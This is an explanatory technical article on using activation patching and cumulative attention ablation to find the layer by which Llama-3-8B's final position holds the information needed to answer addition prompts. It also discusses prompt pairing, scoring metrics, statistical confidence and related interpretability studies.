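# Activation patching and cumulative attention ablation for locating where a language model finalises its answer

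## How information reaches the position where the answer is read

Activation patching and cumulative attention ablation are experiments from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a language model's output by analysing the computation that produces it. In both experiments, researchers change part of the model's internal state while it processes a prompt and check whether the output changes. Together, they can locate the last layer at which information must still move from elsewhere in the prompt to the position where the answer is read for the model to answer correctly.

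Such a layer can exist because a language model computes its next word from its internal state at the final position of the prompt. If the answer depends on a number near the beginning, the model must first move information about that number to the final position. Addition is a clean test case. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) combined the two experiments on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using prompts of the form "Calculate: 347+76 = ", where the correct continuation is "423".

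### One block, two additions

A language model first splits its input into tokens. Llama-3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so 347 and 423 are one token each. Judging by the splits shown for the same model in *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), the prompt has nine tokens: a marker that opens every sequence, "Calculate", the colon, a space, "347", "+", "76", the equals sign with the space before it, and a final space on its own. The model has to produce 423 from the position of that final space.

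At each position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that depends only on the token. It then passes through a stack of blocks, 32 in Llama-3-8B, each of which adds its output to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far.

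A block has two parts, or sublayers. Attention comes first, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Write $h_i^k$ for the vector at position $i$ after block $k$, with $h_i^0$ for the embedding. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, block $k$ performs two additions:

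$$m_i^k = h_i^{k-1} + \text{Attn}^k(h_1^{k-1}, \dots, h_i^{k-1})$$

$$h_i^k = m_i^k + \text{MLP}^k(m_i^k)$$

Almost everything that follows depends on what stands inside the brackets. The MLP takes one vector, the one at its own position. Attention takes the vectors at every position up to and including $i$. It consists of several heads working in parallel (32 per block in Llama-3-8B), and each head computes

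$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j^{k-1} W$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix belonging to that head. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, and they depend on how well the vector at position $i$ matches the vector at position $j$. When a head puts weight on some earlier position $j$, part of the content of that position's vector ends up in the vector at $i$. This is cross-token routing.

Only attention moves information between positions. The equations leave out a normalisation step before each sublayer, but that step also rescales one vector at a time. Arora (2022) points out in *Some intuitions about transformers* that MLPs and normalisation process each position separately, though they can use whatever attention has already put there. Arora also notes that the number of layers limits how many times information can move, so a model with 12 layers has 12 opportunities to move it,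 however many heads each layer contains.

### From 347 and 76 to the last position

After the final block, the model multiplies each position's vector by a matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) stress in *PatchLens* that this happens at every position, so the model also predicts what follows "347" and what follows "+". Only the prediction at the last position is used to continue the prompt. Each further token requires appending the previous one and running the model again.

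Since every sublayer only adds, the scores at the last position $n$ split into a sum. Leaving normalisation aside again:

$$\text{scores} = \Big( h_n^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{32} \text{Attn}^k(h_1^{k-1}, \dots, h_n^{k-1}) + \sum_{k=1}^{32} \text{MLP}^k(m_n^k) \Big) W_U$$

The operands 347 and 76 can enter this expression only through the attention terms, because $h_n^0$ is the embedding of a space and the MLP terms depend only on what the last position already holds. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a toy model that has no layers. It cannot move information between tokens, so the best it can do is predict the next token from the present one. Similarly, Llama-3-8B with all its attention removed would have only the space to work from and would give the same output for every sum.

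A position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "347" therefore cannot contain anything about 76 at any layer, but the vectors at "76" and the equals sign can contain information about both numbers. The architecture allows a model to add the two numbers at "76" and pass the sum to the last position, or to pass the numbers separately and add them there.

In Llama-3-8B, the evidence suggests that information about each operand reaches the final position separately. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on a different arithmetic prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Very few heads mattered, and each of those copied information from a single operand or operator position to the final one. Mamidanna and colleagues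 studied three-number sums and found a head in block 17 that puts its weight on the first number, and two heads in block 16 that put theirs on the second and the third. The two results agree well, but the one from Nikankin and colleagues is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention, while an attention pattern shows only where a head places its weight.

Other work on arithmetic also finds signs that operand information reaches the position where the answer is read. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) compared the inputs of the MLPs with the two operands over 1,000 prompts. Similarity to both operands rose sharply in the layers it numbers 12 to 17, which also contain the heads it identifies as important. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) converted the last position's state into token predictions after every sublayer.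 Operands were the top prediction after certain attention sublayers in 45–49% of queries, but never appeared among the top predictions after MLPs. The paper concludes that usually only one of the two operands reaches the last position, which is hard to reconcile with the model getting sums right. The other operand may be carried in a form that does not show up as a number token.

Elhage and colleagues observe that information added to the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. An operand that a head delivers in block 16 therefore remains available to the MLPs in later blocks. Nikankin and colleagues trace the rise of the correct answer to MLPs in the middle and later layers.

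### Three questions in one

"Where does the model finalise its answer?" sounds like a single question. For the sum above it could mean any of these:

- By which layer has the last position received everything it needs from the earlier tokens? (arrival)
- By which layer has the model worked out 423 from 347 and 76? (computation)
- From which layer on would the model's output layer, if applied early, return 423? (readability)

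Information can reach the position where the answer is read many layers before or after the model computes the answer, and the order isn't certain in advance. If the operands travel to that position separately, they arrive before the model adds them. A model that added the numbers at the position of "76" and then sent the result along would finish the computation before the information arrived.

Readability is the easiest to measure, which is probably why people often use it as a proxy for the others. The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate state. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) writes the prediction at layer $i$ as $p_i = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_i))$, where LN is the normalisation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. How early an answer becomes readable depends a good deal on the method used to read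 it. Mamidanna and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama-3-8B and saw the correct sum emerge clearly among the top three tokens only around block 25, some eight blocks after the heads that bring in the operands. Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer and could recover the answer from about the middle of the network.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) gives direct evidence that the last position can hold an answer in a different form from the one the output layer uses. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions and averaged the last-position states of all questions with the same answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, the share of questions whose state was nearest the average for their own answer rose from 32% after block 14 to 71% after block 15. Rana then edited every state to remove the directions that the unembedding uses for the answer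 names. Late in the network, the share was 94% both before and after this edit.

An answer can also be readable from a state without the model using it. Just before that jump, 28% to 35% of states, depending on the model, were already closest to the average for the correct answer, compared with 6–8% when Rana shuffled the answers. But at the depths tested before the jump, shifting a state from the average for the model's wrong answer to the average for the correct one fixed at most 1% of wrong answers. The same kind of shift near the end of the network fixed 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at the jump and overwrite anything added earlier, but says this is untested, and measuring readability cannot settle when the answer arrives.

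### Copying a state in, taking a component out

Studying how information reaches the position where the answer is read requires intervening on the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the two basic operations. Activation patching replaces some of the model's internal states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average over many prompts.

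Suppose a researcher saves the last position's state after block $k$ while the model processes "Calculate: 512+130 = ", then uses it to replace the corresponding state in a run on 347+76. The earlier positions still hold 347 and 76, and attention in the remaining blocks can still read from them. If the model still outputs 642, the copied vector already contained the information that distinguishes the two sums, and what attention read afterwards was not enough to change the result.

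Ablation gets at the same thing from the other side. Remove attention from block $k+1$ to the end, and each remaining update at the last position shrinks to

$$h_n^{l} = h_n^{l-1} + \text{MLP}^{l}(h_n^{l-1}), \qquad l > k$$

The final state now depends only on $h_n^k$. If the model still outputs 423, all the information needed for that answer had reached position $n$ by block $k$.

Both experiments directly test when information reaches the final position, but showing when the model computes the sum requires other evidence. For example, two models could add 347 and 76 at different points even if the last information reaches the final position in block 17 in both. One model might move the two numbers to the final position and add them there in blocks 18 to 25, while the other adds them at the position of "76" and moves 423 to the final position. If the final position's state after block 17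 is replaced with the state from a prompt whose answer is 642, both models output 642. If attention is switched off from block 18 onward, both still output 423.

Knowing the layer at which information arrives is still useful, because it narrows the search for the rest of the computation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how several models add digit by digit, first identifies the earliest layer at which operand information has reached the final token. It then looks for addition neurons only in the MLPs after that point, on the reasoning that earlier layers at that position lack the operand information they would need.

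### Counting the layers

Papers on this subject number layers differently, so the same layer number can refer to different blocks. Here block $k$ is the $k$-th block counted from 1, so Llama-3-8B has blocks 1 to 32, and "the state after block $k$" is $h^k$. *The Depth of a Prediction* and Rana also count from 1. Mamidanna and colleagues count from 0, so their layers 15 and 16 are blocks 16 and 17 here.

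Yan's layer numbers are harder to convert. The main text numbers layers from 1 to 32, but the appendix stops at 31, as if counting from 0. The abstract places the boundary near layer 17, and the introduction places it near layer 16. The text and the results table also differ by one layer on how late attention ablation must start to leave accuracy intact. A difference of one block hardly affects the broad picture, but it matters when comparing Yan's boundary with the two blocks that Mamidanna and colleagues single out, because those two blocks are adjacent.

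The two experiments number blocks differently, which creates a second off-by-one. A patch is numbered by the block whose output it replaces, and an ablation by the first block where it disables attention. A patch after block 17 and an ablation starting at block 18 therefore test the same point in the network.

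## Choosing the prompts, the answer format and the measure

A patching experiment needs two prompts and a rule for deciding whether the patched run gave the source prompt's answer. Attention ablation needs only one prompt, but it depends just as much on the answer format and the scoring rule. A poor choice of prompt, format or rule can shift the apparent boundary by a block or make a gradual change look abrupt.

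### Pairing the prompts

A patch copies the state at position $i$ of the source run into position $i$ of the target run, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding tokens at the same positions. Otherwise a patch before the last position could put the vector for "+" where the target prompt has a number. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers by human preference, handles unequal lengths by copying only the positions that both prompts have. That would work badly here, because it drops the last position of a longer source. Addition in Llama-3-8B avoids the problem, since "7+76" and "512+130" both produce a prompt of nine tokens.

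The two answers also have to differ. If the source is 400+23 and the target is 347+76, the output is 423 whether or not the patch works, so Yan pairs only prompts with different sums. The operands run from 1 to 999 and the sums from 200 to 999. Under those rules, two random prompts would share a sum only about once in 700 draws, so a patched run is very unlikely to produce the source's answer by chance.

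The source and target prompts should differ in both operands. Suppose the first operand reaches the last position by block $k$ and the second arrives in block $k+1$. A researcher patches the last position after block $k$, from 512+130 into 347+76. The copied state contains 512, attention then brings in 76 from the target prompt, and the model outputs 588. Strict transfer correctly counts this as a failure, because the source's answer is 642. But if the source had been 512+76, the same patch would count as a success, and the answer would appear final one block too early. Mamidanna and colleagues found the heads for different operands in adjacent blocks, so this could easily happen.

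Heimersheim and Nanda give the general rule that patching finds only the parts of the model that deal with the difference between the two prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses this to test the same computation in two separate ways. It starts from a question about the number of a's in "apple" and changes either the word (to "ada") or the letter (to "p").

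The choice of prompts can affect what an experiment finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that directly raise the score of "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching identified at most one of the three. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, most of their set-ups identified all three.

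### A real second prompt or added noise

Researchers can also make the second run without a second prompt, by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a different but similar token. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise made the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important at their peak as swapping did. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the operands in addition and subtraction prompts gave peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. The direction of the discrepancy depends on the task, so there is no simple way to correct for noise.

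Zhang and Nanda suggest this happens because noise puts the model into states it doesn't meet in normal use. In the sentences about John and Mary, the three heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name on intact prompts. With noise, they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, but with a swapped name they behaved normally. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend real prompts wherever the tokens can be lined up. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, and add that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still recover the right answer.

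A noised prompt also has no correct answer of its own to compare with the original prompt's answer, so a patch can be scored by answer in only one direction.

With two real prompts, one patch can test both sufficiency and necessity. If the output becomes the source's answer, the copied states were enough to produce it. If the target's answer disappears, the overwritten states were needed for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these are different findings, and the 588 example shows only the second, because the target's answer is gone but the source's answer hasn't appeared. To distinguish such cases, it helps to count how often the patched model outputs the source's sum, the target's sum, some other number, or no number.

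### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

If the unmodified model outputs 652 for 512+130, a patch that copies everything perfectly will also produce 652, which will count as a failure when compared with the correct sum, 642. To avoid this, Yan keeps only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly. Zhang and Nanda drew 200 arithmetic prompts for GPT-J and likewise discarded those it got wrong. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), which studies typos and similar damage to the input, instead keeps examples that the model gets right when the input is intact and wrong when it is damaged, then counts how many a patch repairs.

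If the model answers each prompt correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, this filter keeps a share $p^2$ of the pairs. At 99% accuracy, roughly Yan's baseline, it keeps 98% of them. At 30% accuracy it keeps 9%, and those may well be the easy ones.

Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as the accuracy of their reduced version of the model on prompts that the full model answers correctly. They also report the full model's raw accuracy, which shows how many prompts this filter excludes. For subtraction with two numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness is 0.889, but the full model gets only 51.8% of the prompts right, so the score excludes nearly half of them. For $A-B+C$ in Llama-3-8B, raw accuracy is 0.296 and faithfulness is 0.312, so the full and reduced models are both right on only about 9% of prompts. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model may not solve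 these problems in a consistent way. If so, it may not have a single boundary for them either.

Filtering out the prompts the model gets wrong also hides any improvement. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and switching off some attention breaks 50 of the correct answers and repairs 50 of the wrong ones. Accuracy over all prompts stays at 90%, while accuracy on the filtered set falls from 100% to 94.4%. The filtered figure is the right measure of whether the model still needs the attention to reach its original answers, but testing whether the model gets worse at addition requires the unfiltered figure too.

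### Answers that fit in one token

Yan reads the single highest-scoring next token as an integer and counts any other output as a failure. The whole answer therefore comes from one position in one run, and "the last position" is unambiguous. The sums stop at 999 so that each answer fits in one token. Mamidanna and colleagues set the same upper limit, and Zhang and Nanda kept the operands in their GPT-J additions to 250 or less because that model's tokeniser splits large numbers.

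Qwen and Gemma, two other families of open-weight models, split every number into digits, so 423 becomes three tokens. Reading only the first token would test only the hundreds digit. A patch that transferred only the leading 6 of 642 could then appear to have transferred the whole number. Mamidanna and colleagues call this digit-by-digit splitting the biggest limitation of their analysis and leave a method for such models to future work.

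Reading the remaining digits causes a different problem. The model produces the second digit with "4" appended to the prompt, so the answer comes from a new last position, which starts with only the embedding of "4". Attention has to bring in information about the sum again, either from the operands or from the previous position, where the model may already have worked out more of the sum than its first digit. The same happens for the third digit, so each generated token allows new routing and may have a new boundary. Yan lists this among the limitations of the addition result.

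One workable design would test a single digit at a time:

- Fix the number of digits in each operand, so that all prompts have the same length.
- Append the digits of the answer that come before the one under test.
- Pair prompts whose answers share those digits and differ in the next one.

For the tens digit, the target could be "347+76 = 4", where the next digit is 2, and the source "381+77 = 4", where it is 5. The appended 4 is correct in both. A source whose answer is 642 wouldn't work, because no first digit fits both sums. For the ones digit, the target could be "347+76 = 42" and the source "351+77 = 42", where the next digit is 8. This would give one boundary per digit, and the boundaries might not agree.

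### Exact match, logit difference and probability

Strict transfer counts only exact matches. The main alternatives use the scores that the model gives to individual tokens, known as logits. For a patch, the logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{source answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{target answer})$$

Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the other answer. With source and target runs, that becomes

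$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{target}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{target}}}$$

Probability comes from applying the softmax to all the logits.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the results conflict. The final logits are a sum over sublayers, so each sublayer adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, if we ignore normalisation. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

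Probability also can't fall below zero, which makes it bad at detecting components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two known heads like this in the task about John and Mary. In Zhang and Nanda's first set-up, the correct name had a probability of 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and one of the two heads went undetected. After they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005 and both heads went undetected, although the logit difference still detected them. Addition can have the same problem, since the source's sum will normally have almost no probability in the unpatched target run.

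The logit difference can mislead when locating a boundary, because it rises whether the source's answer gains or the target's answer loses. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that merely breaks the model will lower the target's logit. Suppose the difference is −14 in the target run and +14 in the source run. A patch that broke the model so badly that both sums got the same logit would bring the difference to 0, which rescales to 0.5 and looks like half a success. Checking the two logits separately exposes this, and so does strict transfer, which requires the source's sum to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

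Heimersheim and Nanda advise against exact-match measures for exploring a model, but consider them reasonable for confirming a hypothesis. Looking for a boundary involves both exploration and confirmation. The sweep over layers is exploratory, so a measure that registers partial effects is more informative there. The claim that the last position alone determines the answer is a hypothesis about the model's actual output, so exact match is the natural way to test it.

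### How a gradual change looks like a step

The numbers below are invented. They describe last-token patches in a model where the source's sum gains exactly 4 logits on the target's sum with every block. The two sums are always the top two candidates, and the margin between them is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 1.

| Patch after block | Average margin (logits) | Probability of source's sum at that margin | Strict transfer |
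|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −14 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 6 | −10 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 7 | −6 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 8 | −2 | 0.12 | 2% |
| 9 | +2 | 0.88 | 98% |
| 10 | +6 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 11 | +10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 12 | +14 | 1.00 | 100% |

Every block in the table, including block 9, changes the margin by the same amount. Strict transfer jumps at block 9 only because the margin crosses zero there, which makes block 9 look decisive by that measure.

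Heimersheim and Nanda give a real example of this, in which GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". In a single patching experiment, the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 (in their numbering), and its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly.

Yan's boundary is measured by strict transfer and exact accuracy, so a sharp step could reflect either a sudden or a gradual change in the margin. The step does identify the layer from which the last position's state is enough to determine the output, but it can't show that all the relevant information arrived in one block. Reporting the margin for each layer would help and would take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the logits anyway.

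### Later tests of the advice

The recommendations from 2023 and 2024 are still standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, also recommends logit differences and prompts that differ in a controlled way. Later tests of the methods mostly looked at circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to account for a behaviour. Their numbers therefore don't apply directly to patches that replace a whole state, but some of the problems they found would affect any average over prompts.

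Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the published circuit for the task about John and Mary. The circuit had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Other reasonable ways of running the same test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score changed with the order of the names in the sentence, and it rose substantially when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of averaging first. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

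One would expect scores that extreme from dividing by a number close to zero. Zhang and Nanda saw a similar effect in arithmetic, where a measure from earlier work exaggerated the differences between layers because it divided by the tiny probability of the correct answer in the corrupted run. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) also argue that extremely bad scores on single examples often come from how the score is defined and are largely harmless. They may well be right about the outliers, but that doesn't explain why the order of the names matters. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average, which seems sensible for boundaries too.

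Changing the measure doesn't remove the variation between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. They then searched for circuits with faster, approximate methods on randomly resampled data. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Changing the strength of the noise used to corrupt prompts also changed the circuits, which supports the earlier caution about noise.

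### How many runs are enough

A result of 100% is only as strong as the number of runs behind it. The usual textbook interval for a proportion, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has zero width when there are no failures, as if 20 successes proved that the model never fails. The Wilson interval, which Yan uses, avoids this. For an observed failure rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs, its limits are

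$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With no failures, $\hat p = 0$, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

Since $z^2$ is about 3.84, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure is 3.84/1,003.84, or about 0.4%. After 200 such runs, it is about 1.9%. Getting the limit below 0.1% would take about 3,840 runs without a failure. Yan doesn't state how many pairs the patching test used, so readers can't calculate the limit for its perfect transfer scores.

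The formula assumes independent runs, and pairs that reuse prompts aren't independent. 200 prompts give 39,800 ordered pairs, but a prompt with an unusual final state could cause a failure in every pair where it is the source. Zhang and Nanda patched each of their 145 pairs of factual prompts in both directions, which gives 290 runs but only 145 separate pairs. In the worst case, where success depends entirely on the source prompt, 1,000 pairs built from 200 sources count as only 200 independent runs, and the upper limit is 1.9% instead of 0.4%. Rerunning the same pairs with a different random seed adds no information, because a model that always outputs its top-scoring token should give the same answer each time.

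The simplest remedy is to use each prompt in only one pair. If prompts are scarce, a researcher can resample them at random, keeping all of each prompt's pairs together, and see how much the result varies. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 such resamples for circuits. Resampling works for average margins and for transfer rates in the middle of the range. It fails when every run succeeded, because every resample then contains only successes and the interval again has zero width.

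## Patching the residual stream layer by layer

Once the prompts and scoring rule are chosen, patching takes only a few lines of code. The idea goes back to causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model stores facts. Causal tracing takes three runs, as *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) explains: a normal run, a run with noise added to the tokens that name the subject, and a noisy run with one state restored from the normal run. If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored state carried information the answer depends on. For facts, the decisive states were at the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues found that edits to the model's weights also worked best there, in the middle layers.

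Causal tracing tests states one at a time. To find the layer by which the last position contains all the information needed for the answer, it's enough to split the positions into two groups, the last one and all the others, and swap the states of one group at a time between two real prompts.

### The procedure

Let the source prompt $S$ be "Calculate: 512+130 = ", whose answer is 642, and the target prompt $T$ be "Calculate: 347+76 = ", whose answer is 423. Both have $n = 9$ tokens. The steps below follow Yan, with blocks counted from 1.

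1. Run the model on $S$ and save the state $h_i^L(S)$ for every position $i$ and every depth $L$ from 0 to 32, where $L = 0$ means the embeddings.
2. Run the model on $T$ and pause after block $L$.
3. Overwrite one group of states. A last-token patch sets $h_n^L(T) \leftarrow h_n^L(S)$. A non-last patch sets $h_i^L(T) \leftarrow h_i^L(S)$ for $i = 1, \dots, n-1$.
4. Run blocks $L+1$ to 32 as usual and take the token with the highest score.
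5. Count a success if that token is 642. Record the output either way.
6. Repeat for every $L$, for both kinds of patch and for every pair of prompts, then plot the share of successes against $L$.

The researcher patches the residual stream only once per run, and the later blocks compute their updates from the patched stream. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, patching the last token leaves the other eight positions exactly as they would be in an ordinary run on 347+76.

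With 1,000 pairs, 33 depths and two kinds of patch, this takes 66,000 short runs, which is manageable. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a faster method that treats the model as locally linear and estimates the effect of every possible patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. He finds the approximation decent for small pieces such as the output of one head, but bad for whole residual stream states, so it works badly here.

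### Why the curves have to cross

Write $x$ for the states of the first eight positions after block $L$, and $y$ for the state of the last one. The remaining blocks have nothing else to work from, so the output is some function $F_L(x, y)$. Without any patch,

$$F_L(x_S, y_S) = 642, \qquad F_L(x_T, y_T) = 423$$

A last-token patch produces $F_L(x_T, y_S)$, and a non-last patch produces $F_L(x_S, y_T)$.

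Before block 1, the last position holds only the embedding of a space, which is the same in both prompts, so $y_S = y_T$. The last-token patch changes nothing, and the model outputs 423. The non-last patch replaces every token that differs, which turns the target prompt into the source prompt, and the model outputs 642. After block 32, the output depends only on $y$, so the last-token patch gives 642 and the non-last patch has no effect.

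This is true of any transformer that gets both sums right, however it adds. Nanda likewise calls the two ends of his own patching results obvious. Since last-token transfer must start at 0% and end at 100%, and non-last transfer must do the reverse, the informative results are the depth at which the curves cross, how many blocks the change takes, and whether at some depths neither patch transfers the answer. The curves don't have to be monotonic between their ends.

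The argument depends on both prompts ending in the same token. If they ended in the second operand, a last-token patch before block 1 would change 347+76 into 347+130, and a non-last patch would change it into 512+76. Neither would transfer 642, so the plot would start with a failure that would be uninformative about the model. Yan's prompt avoids this by ending in "= ".

The notation also shows that swapping the prompts' roles makes the non-last patch equivalent to the original last-token patch. With 347+76 as the source and 512+130 as the target, the non-last patch inserts $x_T$ into a run that keeps $y_S$, which again gives $F_L(x_T, y_S)$. A researcher who tests every pair in both directions therefore needs only one kind of patch to produce both curves, which halves the number of runs.

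It follows that the two curves can't both be high at the same depth. Let $t(L)$ be the strict transfer of the last-token patch and $u(L)$ that of the non-last patch, each measured over both directions of every pair. Both come from the same runs, and a run can't output two different sums, so

$$t(L) + u(L) \le 1$$

A total above 100% would point to a bug in the code. More importantly, the experiment can't show directly that the answer is available in both places, because every patched run makes the last position conflict with the rest of the prompt, and the output shows only which one determined the answer.

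The non-last patch also covers eight positions at once. Patching each position separately shows where the information is at every depth. Nanda did this for GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, using two prompts that differed only in who gives the object. The information stayed at the token that names the giver, then moved to the final position during blocks 8 and 9 without appearing at any token in between. For addition, this method needs pairs that differ in only one operand. If both operands differ, patching a single position at the start of the model can't turn 347+76 into 512+130.

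### When neither patch transfers the answer

The share of runs in which neither side wins is

$$g(L) = 1 - t(L) - u(L)$$

A gap appears when $g(L)$ is well above zero over some range of depths. The most likely cause is that only part of the information has reached the last position. The patched run then takes that part from the source and the rest from the target.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found a very clear gap in Llama 2 7B using a translation task. Each prompt gave five examples of single-word translations and then a new word. The source prompt might end with the German word for "book", to be translated into Italian, and the target prompt with the French word for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. The prompts differ in both the concept and the output language, so there are four possible answers. For 200 pairs of prompts, Dumas and colleagues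 copied the last position's state from source to target, one layer at a time, and measured the probability of each answer.

Up to about block 12, the patch had no visible effect, and the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. From block 13 it gave "limone", the Italian word for lemon, which is the answer to neither prompt. From block 17 or 18 (the paper's text and figure differ by one) it gave "libro", the source's answer. Strict transfer would be close to zero throughout the "limone" blocks, so it would not distinguish them from the earlier ones. The output words show that the choice of language reaches the last position four or five blocks before the meaning does.

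The order seems to depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order on factual questions in several languages. They also note that the gap is equally consistent with a model that represents meaning and language separately and with one that settles on the pair of languages first, then looks up a translation for that pair. It took a further experiment with averaged states to tell these apart.

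The same trick works for addition. With 512+130 as the source and 347+76 as the target, a last-token patch has four easily interpreted outcomes:

| Output | First operand | Second operand | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 423 | 347 (target) | 76 (target) | The patched state had no decisive information about either operand |
| 588 | 512 (source) | 76 (target) | Only the first operand had arrived |
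| 477 | 347 (target) | 130 (source) | Only the second operand had arrived |
| 642 | 512 (source) | 130 (source) | Both had arrived, or their sum had |

The heads that Mamidanna and colleagues found in three-number sums deliver the first number one block after the others. If two-number sums worked the same way, a patch after block 16 should often produce 477. Yan's transfer rates leave almost no room for such answers at any depth, which is some evidence that two-number sums don't work this way.

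An output outside the table such as 623, with the source's hundreds digit and the target's last two digits, would suggest that the model handles the digits separately and that some reached the last position before others. Outputs that aren't numbers, or that have no recognisable relation to either prompt, are more likely to mean that the two halves of the patched run are incompatible. For this count to work, the researcher has to pick pairs for which all four sums in the table are different.

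### The latest layer, and why it can be later than arrival

Last-token transfer can first reach 100% in a different block from the one where the information arrived. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gives a good example.

They studied what a model does when a prompt contradicts what it learned in training. A prompt might state that the capital of France is London, instruct the model either to ignore this or to rely on it, and then ask for the capital of France. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could follow both instructions, then patched the last position's residual state with three kinds of pairs:

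- The prompts differ only in the instruction. The patch switched the model's behaviour after block 17.
- Both prompts tell the model to ignore the context, and their correct answers differ. The source's answer began to come through after block 19 and did so fully after block 25.
- Both prompts tell the model to rely on the context, and the contexts name different cities. The change took place mainly between blocks 25 and 29.

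Minder and colleagues describe this as an early, exploratory experiment. They say it lets them deduce only the latest layer at which the intervention succeeds. This wording is a little confusing, because a last-token patch that succeeds at one layer also succeeds at every later layer. They seem to mean that the curve gives an upper limit. The last relevant contribution is in place by that depth, but the curve doesn't show which blocks contributed or when they started.

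Their main experiments replaced only the attention outputs at the last position, in several blocks at once. They began with the first block and added more until the source's answer had a high probability at some intermediate layer, then dropped early blocks as long as the effect persisted. To read an intermediate state, they used a method in which the model itself translates the state into a token. When both prompts say to ignore the context, blocks 14 to 19 brought in most of the answer. The source's answer was then highly probable for several layers, until attention in block 25 lowered its probability again. Patching that block's attention as well was enough to make the source's answer the most probable.

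The residual curve probably rises slowly because later attention can still override a patched answer. Suppose the source prompt asks for the capital of France and the target prompt asks for the capital of Italy. A patch after block 19 puts "Paris" into the last position, but the target prompt still contains "Italy", and attention in block 25 can still act on it. Only a patch after block 25 avoids this. Residual patching therefore can't distinguish an answer that hasn't reached the last position from one that has but will be overridden. Consistent with this, Minder and colleagues note that the residual curves show neither the late suppression nor the particular role of block 25.

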